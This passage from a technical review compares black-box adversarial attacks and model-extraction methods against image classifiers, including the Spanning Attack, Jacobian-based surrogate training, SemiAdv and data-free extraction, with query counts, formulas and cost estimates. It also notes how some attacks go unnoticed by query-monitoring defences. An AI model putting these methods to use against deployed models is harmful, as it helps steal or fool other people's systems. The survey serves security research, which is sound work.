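The two results are compatible because Vardi and colleagues describe the limit of infinitely long training. The trained part of the weights grows without bound, so the random remainder eventually becomes negligible, but after a finite time the remainder may still matter. Smaller starting weights reduce it, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

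Neither paper's theorems cover convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose first layer applies its weights to small patches of an image. The first-layer weights may then be combinations of training patches, but this does not imply that the minimum perturbation lies in the span of whole images.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives evidence that perturbations concentrate in relatively few directions. For each input, it computes a subspace from the network's weights. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace reduced the attack success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal size reduced it only to 25.4%. But a black-box attacker cannot compute this subspace, and the experiment does not measure how much of it ordinary images span.

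### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues attacked pretrained ImageNet networks with an ℓ2 limit of 12.3 and at most 10,000 queries per image. They took both the 1,000 images for the span and the images to attack from ImageNet's validation set, keeping the two groups separate. They attacked 1,000 images in the score-based tests and 100 in the hard-label tests. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean and median number of queries per success.

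| Attack and target | Full input space | Span of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| RGF, ResNet-50 | 97.1%; 590; 358 | 99.1%; 330; 205 |
| RGF, VGG-16 | 96.6%; 390; 256 | 97.5%; 261; 154 |
| RGF, DenseNet-121 | 98.1%; 528; 358 | 99.5%; 272; 154 |
| Sign-OPT, ResNet-50 | 97%; 2,392; 2,143 | 100%; 1,053; 647 |
| Sign-OPT, VGG-16 | 100%; 1,665; 1,450 | 100%; 841; 573 |
| Boundary attack, ResNet-50 | 72%; 4,134; 3,291 | 88%; 3,198; 2,570 |

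Restricting RGF to the span reduced its mean number of queries by 33% to 49%. The median fell from 358 queries to 205, which corresponds to a drop from seven steps to four if each step takes 51 queries and one further query checks the first image. The advantage over RGF in the full space also held at the other perturbation limits that Wang and colleagues tried.

The method also works with hard labels, because it changes only the source of the random directions. Sign-OPT needed about half as many queries when it drew directions from the span. The boundary attack, a random walk along the edge of the misclassified region, mainly improved its success rate. Sign-OPT's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 97% to 100%, a difference of only three of the 100 images tested.

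### How much of the gradient the span must contain

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues also applies to directions drawn from a subspace. Let A² be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the span. When all M basis directions are equally likely, the matrix C in the theorem is

C = (1/M) · Σ e_i e_iᵀ

With g as the gradient, this gives gᵀCg = A²‖g‖²/M and gᵀC²g = A²‖g‖²/M². The share that q random tests capture is then the RGF formula for M dimensions, multiplied by A²:

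share = A² · q / (M + q − 1)

Fifty tests capture an expected 0.033% in the full space. In a 1,000-dimensional span, they capture A² × 50/1,049, or about 4.8% of what the span contains.

| Share of the gradient in a 1,000-dimensional span | Share captured by 50 tests | Compared with the full space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (average for a random span) | 0.032% | 0.95 times |
| 0.70% | 0.033% | Equal |
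| 1.4% | 0.067% | 2 times |
| 2.2% | 0.106% | 3.2 times |

A random span therefore gives no advantage, but a span that contains only 1.4% of the gradient's squared length doubles the captured share. The attack can work well even if almost all of the gradient lies outside the span, so its success is not evidence for the much stronger claim that minimum perturbations lie inside it.

Wang and colleagues do not report A², but their query counts allow a rough estimate. If the number of steps is inversely proportional to the cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient, reducing the mean from 590 to 330 queries requires a similarity 1.8 times as high. The captured share is the square of this similarity, so it must be 3.2 times as large. The span would then contain about 2.2% of the gradient's squared length, roughly three times as much as a random span. This is probably because neighbouring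 values are similar in both photographs and gradients, so combinations of photographs contain more of the smooth patterns found in gradients.

As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with images of random pixel values. The smaller search space did not help by itself. On ResNet-50, RGF averaged 654 queries with the random images, compared with 590 in the full space, and its success rate fell from 97.1% to 96.0%.

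If steps depend on cosine similarity as above, the attack should need only about 2% more queries with this control, but it needed 11% more. A fixed span also limits total progress. Under an ℓ2 limit of 12.3, a perturbation within the span can move the image at most 12.3 × A along the gradient, which is 1.0 for a random span. In the ZOO experiments, the white-box attack changed images by an average of 0.37 to fool Inception-v3, so an attack within a random span should still succeed on most images but may fail on some of the hardest. This would explain why the median stayed at 358 queries even though the mean and the failure rate rose. The calculation treats the gradient as constant, although it changes over a long attack.

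### How many images, and which ones

Wang and colleagues tested sets of 100 to 1,000 images with RGF on ResNet-50. Larger sets worked better throughout this range, and about 400 images were enough to outperform RGF in the full space. They expect the benefit to peak at some larger size and then decline, because a span that fills the whole input space no longer restricts the search.

The share formula does not explain why fewer than 400 images were too few, because a span of 100 images would need only 0.1% of the gradient's squared length to match the full space, and a span of 1,000 only 0.7%. The limit on total progress is a more likely explanation. If the estimated 2.2% were spread evenly over the 1,000 images, a span of 100 would allow a movement of at most 0.6 along the gradient, a span of 400 about 1.2, and a span of 1,000 about 1.8.

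The source of the photographs made little difference in the experiments with RGF on ResNet-50:

| Source of the directions | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input space | 97.1% | 590 | 358 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 99.1% | 330 | 205 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes only | 99.1% | 317 | 205 |
| Flickr8k photographs | 99.0% | 318 | 205 |
| Random pixel values | 96.0% | 654 | 358 |
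| All classes, top 800 singular vectors | 99.1% | 354 | 205 |
| All classes, bottom 800 singular vectors | 99.1% | 299 | 154 |

The attacker apparently does not need images of the target's classes. Wang and colleagues describe Flickr8k as very different from ImageNet, but both consist of ordinary photographs, and some of ImageNet's came from Flickr. The test does not show whether photographs would help against a classifier of medical scans, for example, or whether drawings would help against ImageNet models.

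The last two rows come from a variant that keeps only part of the span. Singular value decomposition sorts the basis vectors by how strongly the images extend along each one, from the strongest common patterns at the top to weaker details at the bottom. Wang and colleagues kept either the top or the bottom 800 of the 1,000 vectors. Using the bottom 800 lowered the mean from 330 to 299 queries, and using the top 800 raised it to 354.

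By the share formula, dropping 200 directions improves each estimate if they contain less than 19% of the part of the gradient that lies in the span. The strongest patterns therefore seem to contain less than that, and the weakest ones more. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the data manifold, the curved surface near which natural images are thought to lie. A direction can point away from this surface and still lie in the span, because the span can have more dimensions than the surface, just as a curved line can span a plane. The weakest patterns all lie in the span, so the experiment does not test the directions that Melamed and colleagues studied, which are perpendicular to all the images.

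### Comparison with labelled data

Wang and colleagues contrast their use of fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images with the 75,000 labelled ones that the Subspace Attack used to train its reference models for ImageNet. The two attacks' results are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues tested the Subspace Attack under an ℓ∞ limit and on different target networks. They also compared it with the bandit attack, a stronger baseline than the plain RGF that Wang and colleagues used to measure the Spanning Attack's reductions.

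For a closer comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted the Subspace Attack to their own setting and gave it 1,000 labelled images. It succeeded on 58.7% of test images on ResNet-50, with a mean of 641 queries per success, and on 68.6% on VGG-16 and 59% on DenseNet-121. Plain RGF, which uses no auxiliary data, did far better on all three networks.

This is unsurprising, because 1,000 images is only about one per class. A network trained on so few can hardly learn to tell the classes apart, and the Subspace Attack takes all its directions from such networks. Even an attacker with 1,000 labelled images would do better to ignore the labels and use the span of the images. The test shows that 1,000 labelled images are too few for the Subspace Attack to overtake the Spanning Attack, but not how many it would need.

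P-RGF, which biases its random directions towards the gradient of a fully trained surrogate, is a better comparison for the Spanning Attack. Both were tested under ℓ2 with the same perturbation limit, query cap and underlying RGF method, and on two of the same network architectures. RGF alone averaged 673 queries on ResNet-50 and 749 on VGG-16 in P-RGF's tests, but 590 and 390 in the Spanning Attack's. The two papers used different images and probably different trained copies of the networks, so only the relative savings in queries are worth comparing.

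The table gives each method's reduction in queries compared with the RGF result in the same paper. The figures in brackets also include failed attacks, counted as 10,000 queries each. The first row is for tiling, which needs no images.

| Method | Auxiliary data | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF with tiling | None | 36% (36%) | 50% (52%) |
| Spanning Attack | 1,000 unlabelled images | 44% (52%) | 33% (30%) |
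| P-RGF | Surrogate, almost certainly trained on about 1.28 million labelled images | 61% (57%) | 56% (52%) |

The surrogate saved more queries than the unlabelled images did on both targets. On ResNet-50, the difference nearly disappears when failed attacks are included, because the span also raised the success rate from 97.1% to 99.1%. The difference remains large on VGG-16, where RGF's median in the Spanning Attack's tests was only 256 queries, or about five steps, which left less room for improvement.

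Tiling makes it harder to tell how much the unlabelled images contribute. It reduced queries less than the span did on ResNet-50 and more on VGG-16, without using any images. The Spanning Attack's main comparisons were all with attacks that search the full input space, so they do not show whether 1,000 photographs give an attacker any information beyond the fact that neighbouring values in a gradient tend to be similar. Testing tiled RGF on the same networks and images would help to settle this.

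An attacker with a surrogate could also use the span. Cheng and colleagues derive the best weight for a surrogate's gradient when the random directions come from a subspace, and they apply the result to tiling. With 50 test directions, the surrogate should replace them entirely once its squared cosine similarity with the target's gradient reaches 99A²/M, where M is the dimension of the subspace and A² is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in it. If the span of 1,000 images contains 2.2% of the squared length, the threshold is a cosine similarity of about 0.047, compared with 0.026 in the full space. A surrogate just good enough to replace random queries in the full space would therefore not be good enough to replace queries within the span.

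## Unlabelled images labelled by the target itself

The Spanning Attack uses unlabelled images only as a source of search directions. An attacker can also train a surrogate on such images, using the target's predicted classes as labels, and rely on transfer alone. The number of queries then doesn't depend on how many images are attacked.

### A training set grown from a few images

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues assume a target that returns only hard labels. Their attacker starts with a seed set of 100 or 150 images and repeats three steps:

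1. Query the target with every image that has no label yet.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. Add a shifted copy of each image to the set.

The shift depends on the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each of its outputs responds to each pixel value. For an image x that the target assigned to class c, the copy is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x))

where F_c is the surrogate's output for class c, and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The surrogate's output changes quickly in this direction, so labels for the new images should help to locate the target's class boundaries. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, their surrogates failed to learn.

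The set doubles in each round, so n seed images require n·2^r queries after r rounds. For example, 100 seeds require 6,400 queries after six rounds.

For the main test, the researchers uploaded the MNIST digits to a service run by MetaMind, which trained a 95% accurate classifier and hid its weights. They attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step as large as the perturbation limit allows. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 used to test the Subspace Attack on CIFAR-10.

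| Seed images | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from the MNIST test set | 9,600 | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 67.0% | 78.7% |

The query counts follow from the doubling rule. The success rates cover the whole test set, including the roughly 5% of images that the target misclassified without an attack. Using seeds from another source lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 14 percentage points but the success rate by less than 6. This was an early sign that a surrogate need not be very accurate.

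Doubling the set every round soon takes a large number of queries, so the researchers doubled it for only the first few rounds and then added shifted copies of 400 randomly chosen images per round. With 100 seeds and three doublings, ten rounds take 100·2³ + 7·400 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also reversed the direction of the shift from time to time, which improved the surrogate.

With both changes, six rounds took 2,000 queries. The researchers tested this version on MNIST classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. Neural-network surrogates reached success rates of 95.7% and 91.6%, respectively. Without the changes, they reached 96.8% and 97.2% with 6,400 queries. MNIST is an easy dataset and the limit was generous, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

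The same experiments showed that a surrogate can get around defences that only hide the gradient. One target was trained on adversarial examples with perturbations of 0.15. With the attack's perturbations limited to 0.3, the fast gradient sign method made it misclassify 10% of images using the target's own gradient and 39% using the surrogate's. When the training perturbations were as large as the attack's, both rates fell to about 1%.

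### Guessing most of the labels

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SemiAdv*, start from a large pool of real images. Their attacker asks the target to label a small part of the pool and infers the other labels by semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The procedure closely follows *MixMatch* (2019), a general method for semi-supervised learning:

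1. Query the target once with each of a few randomly chosen images and keep the hard labels.
2. Make several randomly cropped or resized copies of each unlabelled image, and average the surrogate's predicted probabilities over the copies.
3. Sharpen the average by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
4. Blend each image with a randomly chosen one, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
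5. Train the surrogate on the blends, then return to step 2 with the improved surrogate.

With T = 0.5, sharpening squares the probabilities. If the average is 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for deer, the guessed label becomes 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Training on this label pushes the surrogate towards more confident predictions, and using one label for all the copies trains it to predict the same class however the image is cropped.

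Some guessed labels are wrong, especially early on. The training loss is the cross-entropy for labels from the target and the squared difference for guessed labels. A wrong guess does less damage this way, because the squared difference between two sets of probabilities is at most 2, while the cross-entropy has no upper limit.

After training, the attacker runs a variant of projected gradient descent on the surrogate and sends the result to the target. Each training query is an ordinary, unaltered image sent only once. A defender who looks for many nearly identical inputs arriving within a short time would therefore find nothing unusual.

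### Results on CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues randomly split each dataset's training images in half. They trained the targets on one half and gave the attacker the other without its labels. The CIFAR-10 results are for untargeted attacks, averaged over three target networks and two surrogate networks.

| Queries | Agreement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| 200 | 65.0% | 62.1% |
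| 400 | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| 800 | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| 1,600 | 84.9% | 84.3% |

The first column of percentages gives a measure that Fan and colleagues call "similarity". They describe it only as an accuracy, but it is probably agreement on the test images.

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 400 raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, while the next 1,200 queries added only 11. On MNIST, where 100 labels were enough for 95% agreement, the success rate rose from 79% to 91% over the same range. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, reaching 55% on CIFAR-10 after 1,600 queries.

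The choice of surrogate network mattered most when labels were scarce. With 100 queries on CIFAR-10, an EfficientNet surrogate averaged 56% and a wide residual network 39%, but with 1,600 queries the wide residual network was slightly ahead. The choice of white-box attack also mattered. On the same surrogates trained with 1,600 labels, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 56% of images.

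The unlabelled pool is a much stronger resource than it sounds. For CIFAR-10, it contained 25,000 images from the same source as the target's training data. CIFAR-10's creators had already removed pictures that did not clearly show one of the ten classes, so the attacker benefits from human labelling work without ever seeing the labels. Fan and colleagues did not test a pool from another source.

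Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, measured how much such a pool contributes to copying a CIFAR-10 classifier. They too combined labels from the target with MixMatch. The table compares the copy's agreement with the target when it was trained on the labelled images alone and when it was also trained on the rest of the pool.

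| Queries | Labelled images only | With the unlabelled pool |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

With the pool, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 queries did without it. The copy also agreed with its target more often than SemiAdv's surrogates did after 1,600 queries. One likely reason is that the pool was the target's entire training set of 50,000 images, twice as many as SemiAdv had. Jagielski and colleagues did not test whether adversarial examples made on these copies fooled the target.

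### Attacks with even less: the no-box setting

Black-box attacks used unlabelled images before SemiAdv, which Fan and colleagues call the first that needs only unlabelled images. The seed images in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had no labels until the attacker queried the target, and the Spanning Attack used unlabelled images in 2020. Fan and colleagues' narrower claim, to be the first to attack with unlabelled data through semi-supervised learning, may be correct, although Jagielski and colleagues had already trained surrogates this way for another purpose.

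A further counterexample to the broad claim uses no queries at all. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, assume an attacker who has at most 20 images, including the one to be attacked, and cannot query the target. An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and learns little that carries over to other models. Li and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on one of three tasks:

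- Rotation: turn a rotated image upright.
- Jigsaw: restore an image after its four quarters have changed places.
- Prototypes: given any image from one of two classes, output the same fixed example of that class.

Of the three tasks, only the prototype task requires class labels, because the model must learn to tell the two classes apart.

An autoencoder has no class scores for the attacker to lower, so Li and colleagues defined a substitute. Let R(x) be the model's output for image x and t₀ the output it should produce. The "probability" of the correct output is

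p = exp(−‖R(x) − t₀‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖R(x) − t_j‖²)

where the sum includes t₀ and several images from another class. The attack changes x to make p smaller, which moves the output away from the correct image and towards the others. A second stage then enlarges the resulting change in the model's internal representation, because perturbations that strongly affect this representation tend to transfer better.

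The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images and eight target networks. The table shows the targets' mean accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Labels used to train it | Targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers, 20 images | Two classes | 81.3% |
| Plain autoencoder, 20 images | None | 57.8% |
| Jigsaw, 20 images | None | 46.0% |
| Rotation, 20 images | None | 45.4% |
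| Prototypes with 20 decoders, 20 images | Two classes | 31.3% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1,000 classes, 1.2 million images | 36.3% |

The rotation version used no labels in training and no queries, and it reduced the targets' accuracy to below 50%. The attack step needs images of another class, but in a random collection covering 1,000 classes, almost any other image would work.

The prototype version outperformed the pretrained network, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Li and colleagues ran the second stage on their own models but, as far as their description shows, ran only a basic iterative attack on the ResNet-50. The ℓ∞ limit was also 0.1, twice the 0.05 used in the ImageNet tests described earlier, and a larger limit makes transfer easier. The method needs fewer labels and queries but more computation, since each small group of images requires its own model and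 up to 15,000 training iterations.

### When the queries pay for themselves

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yan and colleagues, the bandit attack averaged 713 queries per success on the wide residual network. At that rate three images take 2,139 queries, so SemiAdv, which uses a one-off 1,600, needs fewer in total from the third image on. On the other two targets, where the bandit attack averaged 373 and 1,160 queries, SemiAdv needs fewer in total from the fifth and second image on, respectively.

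This saving comes with a lower success rate. SemiAdv fooled its targets on 84% of images, while the bandit attack fooled the wide residual network on 98.8%. The two experiments also differ in their targets and possibly in their perturbation limits. Fan and colleagues give no figure for their limit but say it matches the one Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) used in *DaST*, an attack whose surrogate learns from generated images.

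If the target returns scores, the attacker can combine the two attacks by running the bandit attack only on images where the surrogate's example fails. The bandit attack averages 824 queries per image, counting the images on which it fails. If the remaining 16% of images were no harder than average, they would add about 130 queries per image when averaged over all images, and the combination would still take fewer queries than the bandit attack alone from the third image on. But they are probably harder. If they take more than about 5,200 queries each, the combination saves no queries, however many images the attacker has.

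A smaller budget may suit an attacker with few images. With 400 labels, SemiAdv succeeded on 74% of images, and getting those labels took fewer queries than the bandit attack averaged per success.

The break-even point is much higher against a more efficient attack. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each gradient entry. It starts with random signs and reverses all of them, then those in each half of the image, each quarter and so on, keeping every reversal that raises the loss. On a standard MNIST network, it needed an average of 12 queries per image. At that rate, SemiAdv's 1,600 queries would be enough for about 133 attacks.

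### Whether SemiAdv's comparison is fair

In Fan and colleagues' main table, SemiAdv uses 1,600 queries, while SignHunter uses 10,622 on MNIST and 12,510 on CIFAR-10, at similar success rates. These counts are not directly comparable, because SemiAdv's 1,600 queries cover the entire test set of 10,000 images, or 0.16 queries per image, whereas SignHunter makes new queries for every image.

If the SignHunter figures are per image, the table understates SemiAdv's advantage for an attacker with many images. But the figures are hundreds of times higher than the average Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reported for MNIST, and above the cap of 10,000 queries those two set in their experiments. Fan and colleagues define their query number as an upper bound on the queries a method can use, which may explain part of the gap.

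The Bayes attack, a hard-label method, has a similar discrepancy. The table lists 2,756 queries on MNIST and 7,588 on CIFAR-10, but *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which introduced the attack, limited it to 1,000.

The MNIST success rates for DaST appear to come from the DaST paper. All six, for untargeted and targeted attacks, match the figures there to two decimal places, including those for the "Pre-Trained" baseline. Zhou and colleagues attacked a network with four convolutional layers, not the three networks used to test SemiAdv.

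The figures are also lower than DaST's best. They come from projected gradient descent, which succeeded on 54% of images when DaST had access to the target's scores. DaST reached 96% with a similar iterative attack, above SemiAdv's 91%. Its best result with hard labels, the closest match to SemiAdv's setting, was 65%. The table also lists more than ten million queries for the pretrained baseline, although a ready-made surrogate needs none.

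Active learning, which chooses the most informative images for the target to label, is a fairer comparison. On MNIST, with 1,600 queries each, SemiAdv succeeded on 91.3% of images and the better version of the active-learning attack on 87.6%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 84.3% and 72.5%. The table lists 6,400 queries for active learning on CIFAR-10, but the text describes the budgets as equal.

Papers in this field often compare attacks made under different conditions. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examines 47 papers on copying image classifiers and concludes that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another. The attackers differ in their data, the outputs they see and their knowledge of the target's architecture, and few papers state their assumptions explicitly.

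### The target as a labelling service

If 250 labels and a good pool are enough to copy a classifier, the pool may matter more than the target's answers. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that this is generally so. They argue that an attacker's access to in-distribution data matters more than the method for choosing queries, and that the target mostly just supplies labels.

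They illustrate the argument with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the boundary follows this line everywhere, an attacker can find it with two well-chosen queries, even far from the data that the classifier was built for. If the boundary bends outside the region containing that data, queries there reveal only the bends, and an attacker who does not know where the region lies must map the whole input space.

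Their main experiments used a CIFAR-10 target with an accuracy of 95.5%. The basic attacker queried it with a random part of its own training set. The surrogate reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the set and 92.1% with 50%.

Shafran and colleagues then let the attacker add images from other sources, such as other datasets or random pixels, until the number of queries equalled the size of the training set. An attacker who started with 1% of the training set improved by up to 50%, while one who started with half of it improved by at most 1.4%. Images from other sources can therefore partly replace in-distribution data when the attacker has very little of it.

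In another test, they changed the target so that it gave consistent but misleading outputs whenever its confidence was low, as it often is on unfamiliar images. The additional images then helped much less, and sometimes made the surrogate worse than one trained without them. This supports the argument that these images help only when the target's outputs for them reflect how it handles its normal inputs.

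Shafran and colleagues tested whether the target provides more than labels by training surrogates on the same images with the target's full probabilities, its hard labels or the true labels from the dataset. The surrogates were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed.

However, this test was unlikely to find a difference. The attacker's images came from the target's own training set, where a well-trained network usually predicts nearly every label correctly. The target's hard labels would then have been almost identical to the true ones, and most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The test also measured accuracy on the original task rather than agreement with the target or attack success, for which learning the target's mistakes could be useful.

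Jagielski and colleagues found a case in which the target's answers were slightly better than the dataset's labels for training a surrogate. Their target was an ImageNet classifier that had been trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained the surrogate, a 200-layer ResNet, on a tenth of ImageNet's training images, once with ImageNet's labels and once with the target's probabilities. Using the target's probabilities instead of the labels raised the surrogate's top-five accuracy (the share of images whose true class was among its five highest scores) from 83.5% to 84.8%, and its top-five agreement with the target from 85.0% to 86.4%.

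### Twenty million queries or 3,000 images

Shafran and colleagues also ask when copying a model costs less than building one. They put the price of labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at $2,400, or 4 cents each, and treat collecting the images as practically free. An attack that generates its own images and sends 20 million queries is worthwhile only if each query costs less than $0.00012 ($2,400 / 20,000,000). An attacker with 3,000 in-distribution images can pay up to 80 cents per label ($2,400 / 3,000).

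At the earlier price of $1.50 per 1,000 requests, each query costs $0.0015. That is more than twelve times what the attacker with 20 million queries can afford per query, but far below 80 cents. Labelling the 3,000 images would cost $4.50 with the target and $120 with people paid 4 cents per image.

The 80-cent limit is too generous because it compares the price of 3,000 labels with the price of a full training set, and the two don't produce equally good models. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, even 5,000 images produced a surrogate 16 percentage points less accurate than the target. Semi-supervised learning can close much of this gap. Jagielski and colleagues used it to make a 90.6% accurate copy with 1,000 queries, but they also needed the rest of the 50,000 in-distribution images.

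Buying 1,600 labels for SemiAdv would cost $2.40 from the target, or $57.60 from crowd workers at three workers per image and the lowest rate given earlier. The training procedure works the same way with either set of labels. Either sum is small compared with the effort of collecting 25,000 images that match the target's classes as closely as the other half of its dataset does.

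## Surrogates trained on generated images

An attacker who has no suitable images can generate them. In data-free model extraction, a neural network called a generator turns random numbers into images, the target model labels them, and the attacker trains a surrogate on the labeled images. Early versions needed millions of queries. Some recent ones use images from public image generators and need far fewer queries, but those generators were trained on real images.

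In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) first tested whether an attacker could use real images from another source. They sent such images to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate and trained surrogates on its outputs. The last row gives the result of their own attack, which uses no real images.

| Images sent to the CIFAR-10 target | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
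| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 other classes) | 93.5% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 66.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% |
| Generated images, 20 million queries | 88.1% |

CIFAR-100 worked well, probably because it comes from the same collection of pictures as CIFAR-10. Generated images worked better than real images from an unrelated source but worse than real images from a closely related one. The task also matters, since random inputs alone produced a surrogate with over 84% accuracy when the target was an SVHN classifier.

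### Two networks with opposite goals

The attack of Truong and colleagues alternates between two kinds of step:

1. Generate a batch of images, and adjust the generator so that the target and the surrogate disagree more on them.
2. Generate a new batch, query the target with it, and adjust the surrogate so that the two disagree less. Do this five times for every generator step.

The images do not have to look realistic. They only have to bring out differences between the surrogate and the target.

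The disagreement on an image is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits:

L = Σ |v_i − s_i|

where v_i is the target's logit for class i and s_i the surrogate's. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms, which differ from the logits only by a constant that is the same for every class. In the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms recovers them. Without this correction, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% instead of 88.1%. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of disagreement in such training, it was 76.7%. The gradient of that measure shrinks as the surrogate approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from.

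### Where the gradient estimate comes in

To adjust the surrogate, the attacker needs only the gradient with respect to the surrogate's own weights. The target's answers are fixed numbers in that calculation. Adjusting the generator is harder, because a change in its weights θ alters the image x, and the new image alters the outputs of both models. The gradient has two factors:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ)

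The attacker can calculate the second factor exactly. The first depends on how the target responds to changes in the image, so the attacker estimates it with finite differences, as in a score-based attack.

Suppose an image has a single pixel x and there is only one class, for which the target's logit is 3x and the surrogate's is 2x. The logits differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5 and by 0.51 at x = 0.51, so the slope of the disagreement is 1. If raising one of the generator's weights by 0.1 raises the pixel by 0.2, the slope with respect to that weight is 1 × 2 = 2, so the attacker increases the weight to widen the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, estimating the gradient with respect to the image involves 3,072 unknowns, whereas the generator may have millions of weights.

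Truong and colleagues measured the slope along one random direction per image. By the share formula for random directions, this estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.018 with the true gradient, but it never points away from the true gradient. This was essential, since the surrogate's accuracy stayed at or below 20% when they reversed the estimate at random half the time.

Using more directions improves each gradient estimate but leaves a smaller share of the queries for the surrogate. With m directions, each round takes m + 1 queries per image for the generator and five for the surrogate, so the surrogate gets 71% of the queries when m is 1 and 31% when m is 10. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took about 10 million queries with one or three directions and 20 million with ten.

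### Why the budgets run to millions

Increasing the number of queries from 20 million to 30 million raised the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.9%. On SVHN, the surrogate reached 95.2% with two million queries, one percentage point below the target model's accuracy. These counts exclude the queries used to tune the attack's settings, and the attack seems to be sensitive to those settings.

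Gradient estimation used about 5.7 million of the 20 million queries, or two sevenths. The other 14.3 million went into training the surrogate. That is not much more than the ten million images processed in the target's own training, which went through 50,000 images 200 times. But ordinary training needs only one label per image, however often the image is reused, while the generator produces new images for every step, and each needs a new query.

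The surrogate also learns little from the first queries. A generator with random starting weights produces noise, and the target's outputs for noise give little information about how it classifies photographs. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls this the cold-start problem.

An attack without a generator may still need many queries. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) makes each image separately, starting from noise and using estimated gradients to raise the probability that the target assigns to a chosen class. To limit the number of unknowns, it enlarges a 4 × 4 pattern, then switches to an 8 × 8 one when the probability reaches 50%. For colour images, this means 48 unknowns at first and 192 after the switch.

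The method stores the finished images, but it alters them at random in each of 200 training passes and queries the target on every altered copy. Training the surrogate therefore takes 200 queries per image. A set of 50,000 images would need ten million, in addition to the queries used to make them. Mukherjee and colleagues want to compress models rather than attack them, and someone compressing their own model can query it freely. They put the number of queries for an earlier hard-label method of this kind at four billion.

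Attacks that use real images need far fewer queries than data-free attacks. In the 47 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, usually no more than one for each image in the target's training set. Data-free attacks that used millions of queries made at least 100 per training image, and Truong and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 made 400.

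The review lists the most queries that each paper used, so some attacks may have needed fewer. Even so, Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that data-free attacks are a practical threat to models for complex tasks. They cite a survey in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, although others had no limit. They also cite a monitoring defence that can block a suspicious client after about 100 queries. Cost is another obstacle, as the earlier price comparison for 20 million queries showed.

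### Generators that learn from the surrogate

The attacker can avoid estimating gradients by training the generator against the surrogate alone. DaST, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, does this in part. Its generator has a separate branch for each class, and the attacker picks a class at random and asks the corresponding branch for an image. The generator's loss is

e^(−d) + 0.2 · C

where d is the distance between the target's output and the surrogate's, and C is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's prediction and the chosen class. The first term rewards disagreement, and the second keeps the images spread over all classes. Ideally C would use the target's prediction, but its gradient would then pass through the target. Zhou and colleagues use the surrogate's instead, which should become a better stand-in as training goes on. They describe no gradient estimate for the first term either,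 so they presumably treat the target's output in it as a constant.

The method still needed many queries. In a test on an example MNIST classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, the success rate levelled off after about two million queries when the target returned scores and 20 million when it returned hard labels. Success was then above 96% in both cases, but the classifier was weak, with an accuracy of only 92%.

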